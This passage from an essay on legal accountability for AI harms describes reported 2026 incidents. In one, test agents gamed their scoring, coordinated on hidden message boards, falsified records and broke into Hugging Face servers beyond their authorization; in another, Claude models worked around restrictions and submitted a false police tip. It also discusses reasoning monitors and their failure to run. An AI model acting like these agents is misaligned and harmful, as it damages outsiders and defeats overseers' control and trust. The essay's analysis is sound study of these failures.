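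The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how their test was scored. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the practice programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program instead. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden data, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in what they already had.

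The table combines the dates in the METR report with those in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, an agent used an improvised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashed a shared service, and security staff began repairs | The security staff, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
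| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents set up a new message board | Apparently no one |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and spread through its servers | No one at OpenAI |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locked the agents out | Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to their link with the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly | Everyone |

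Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Agents often noted that the attack fell outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

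Written reasoning can be misleading, as when Anthropic's model claimed to have carried the 1. It is better evidence in this case because the agents wrote it before they acted and then followed it. But the investigation had weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, although the researchers found only small tests of falsification.

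OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the researchers, and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers had no access to the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader asked for the kind of access and editorial independence the NTSB has. The comparison is fair, since Uber could not remove text from the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash.

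Investigators could therefore read why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but no one had read this reasoning in time to stop them. OpenAI already had systems that monitored its models' reasoning, but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote plainly. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of what its monitoring would have caught in July.

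Hugging Face, by contrast, had control without knowing why the agents had attacked or, apparently, whose they were. It shut them out a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, but most of the attack was over before it did so. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped early on 12 July, most of them at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

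Even a good explanation gives no one control if it comes too late, and people can stop an attack they can't explain. OpenAI needed to know only that its agents were getting round their restrictions, and one of its teams had evidence of this in May. The company concedes that it should have responded earlier to some of the early signals. That comes close to admitting that it met the epistemic condition, at least as an organisation. It may be that no individual met it, since those who saw the signs in May may not have been the people who restarted the tests in July.

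### A false tip to the police

Anthropic reported much smaller incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

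In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little harm. But a more convincing tip could have led detectives to pursue an innocent person, and Anthropic would not have alerted them for two months.

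The incident would not have been hard to prevent. A model doesn't need a live connection to a police website to show that it can fill in a form, and a person could have approved each submission. Anyone who expected that a model with access to real forms might submit one could have taken these precautions without understanding the model's weights.

A month before this report, Anthropic published an assessment of earlier incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. Anthropic concluded that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. The October incidents are consistent with this conclusion, because a false tip is not a cyberattack. But they are a reason not to read the assessment as a prediction that models will do nothing unintended outside security exercises.

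Anthropic reported the incidents itself, which is a form of answerability, but the police learned of the tip too late for its contents to matter much to them. According to the public accounts, neither Anthropic nor any of its staff has been penalized for it. The delay is more serious than the tip itself, because a believable tip would have been delayed just as long. The tip might seem too minor to blame anyone for.

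### A formula is not an explanation

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. In an Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, resisted explaining how it had reached the result, partly because it considered its method a trade secret. The Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what counts as "meaningful information".

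In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. If the firm claims that something is a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling therefore treats secrecy and length as separate obstacles, much as Burrell does.

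The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can do this without understanding its network. It could rerun Nadia's application with repayments at 40% of her income instead of 46%, and tell her whether the network would have approved the loan. Unlike a reason taken from a simpler model that imitates the network, this answer would be true of the network itself. But it might not help her much. She might learn that the network would also have approved the loan if she had owned one more credit card, but she could not tell from this whether the bank considers credit cards a good sign or its network is faulty.

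A few such tests probably wouldn't always amount to an account of the "principles" applied. If they don't, a firm that can't say more about its network will have to use a simpler one or break the law. The right also covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. However, the same Court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a lender can't avoid the law just by having an employee sign off on the result.

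### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for lending, hiring and deciding on public benefits. Most of those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. For AI that serves as a safety component in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

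| Article | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers must make a high-risk system clear enough for its users to interpret the output, and must state its accuracy and known limits | Postponed |
| 14 | Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Postponed |
| 26 | Organisations that use a high-risk system must put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight | Postponed |
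| 50 | Developers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it | In force |
| 86 | Organisations must explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects someone, and the main elements of the decision | In force on paper, but of doubtful use |

Article 86 would help Nadia even if a bank employee had made the final decision. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that define them, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. For now, people in Nadia's position are better off relying on the Austrian ruling.

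Articles 13 and 14 mostly require knowledge of how a system behaves. The people who oversee it must understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and remember that they may trust it too much. Omar needs to know much the same about his bus.

The Act's weakness is that it expects overseers who know about overreliance to avoid it, and trials of human oversight give little reason to think they will. Vasquez could override her system at any moment, so a law requiring a trained person with a brake pedal would not by itself have saved Herzberg. If developers satisfy Article 14 by adding a stop button, and their customers satisfy Article 26 by appointing someone to operate it, they may create a new moral crumple zone. Article 14 does call for effective oversight, so much will depend on whether regulators ask for evidence that it is effective, as Green recommends.

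Another gap in the Act is that it generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, though this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers its tests because they were supposed to take place in isolation. A regulator could reply that the tests stopped being isolated when the agents reached another company's servers. The exemption makes sense if dangerous models do harm only after release, but that assumption was more natural when legislators wrote the exemption than it is now.

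### Compensation for a defect that no one can find

Someone who claims compensation in court usually has to prove what went wrong, which is difficult when the product is opaque. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to solve this problem. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that anyone was careless.

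Suppose a hospital buys a new driverless bus in 2027, and the bus hits a visitor in a dark coat. She suspects that it has learned to slow down for white coats instead of people, but she can't prove this from the network's weights. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, such as its test results. If the technology's complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely. Records of several near misses with people in dark coats might be enough. The manufacturer can then try to prove her wrong.

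This puts the burden of opacity on the company that chose to sell an opaque product. The manufacturer may not understand the network either, but it can run thousands of tests with coats of different colours, which the visitor can't do. The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Matthias's lift manufacturer would therefore find it harder to escape liability by arguing that the lifts had changed their own settings.

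Under one of the defences, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, whether or not the manufacturer had it. Individual countries may restrict this defence. If a chatbot turned malicious after training on insecure code, its manufacturer might have been able to use the defence until Betley and colleagues published their results.

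The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the loss from a refused loan, so a person harmed only in that way by an AI system must claim under other laws. The European Commission proposed a companion law to make fault easier to prove in other claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Autonomy and foreseeability in California

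California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, the manager of the letting agency could not defend against a claim over the forged court order by saying that the AI agent had acted on its own.

The law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The manager could still argue that no reasonable person would have expected forgery from an agent told to use only lawful means. This argument's success will depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. The court may excuse him if it asks whether he could foresee a forged court order, but probably won't if it asks whether he could foresee that the agent might deceive a tenant.

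Foreseeability is central to a much larger case, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's poor security practices. In August, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that Alabama had opened an investigation after a group of states wrote to the company.

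The complaint relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court accepts this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the attack came as a surprise. The state does not need to show that anyone foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular. A company that has lost control of its agents dozens of times has good reason to expect that they will eventually harm an outsider. The number of incidents that happened before July will matter a great deal, since later ones can't have served as a warning.

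OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could backfire as a defence, because if every major lab has identified the danger, OpenAI could foresee it.

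The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, this would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is roughly the value of the computing credits that Wijk and colleagues used in their six days at OpenAI. If the court instead counted every person whom the company had misled about safety, the total could be enormous. The case has only begun, and these are still allegations.

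### Who pays and who is to blame

These laws do more to settle who pays and who must explain than who deserves blame, and a court can apply any of them without deciding whether anyone is culpable. The Austrian ruling and Article 86 give people a right to an explanation, which addresses what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call accountability gaps. Articles 14 and 26 assign duties in advance, so fewer people can say safety was someone else's job.

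Under the Product Liability Directive, a case can be settled without anyone asking whether someone was at fault. The manufacturer of the hospital bus owes the visitor the same compensation whether its engineers were careful, lazy or dishonest, and its insurer may pay. If everyone was careful, this is a good result, because the victim gets help and nobody becomes a scapegoat. The manufacturer also has a financial reason to make the bus safer. But if an engineer knew about the white coats and kept quiet, the visitor may never find out, because she doesn't have to prove fault to be compensated. She may be paid without getting the kind of answer that even Kiener's careful lorry driver owes the parents.

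AB 316 only partly answers Matthias's argument. He thought makers and operators escape responsibility because they can't predict a learning machine, not simply because the machine acts on its own, and the law still lets them plead that they could not foresee the harm. If that plea fails, they could have expected harm of that kind, so there was probably no responsibility gap to close. If it succeeds, the victim may have no claim under ordinary negligence law. Product liability may then provide compensation, but without establishing that anyone was to blame.

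That seems right for harm that careful people could not have expected, but it would be wrong for Tempe or Hugging Face, where people inside the company had seen warning signs. California's lawsuit could lead to a public finding that OpenAI knew of the danger and went ahead, which would be much closer to blame than a compensation payment is. It might also end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing. Either way, the defendants are two organisations, and the court would not decide whether anyone who saw the signs in May should have spoken up, or whether anyone who restarted the tests in July should have asked. Of the people involved in the Tempe, Hugging Face and Philadelphia incidents, only Vasquez has a criminal conviction.
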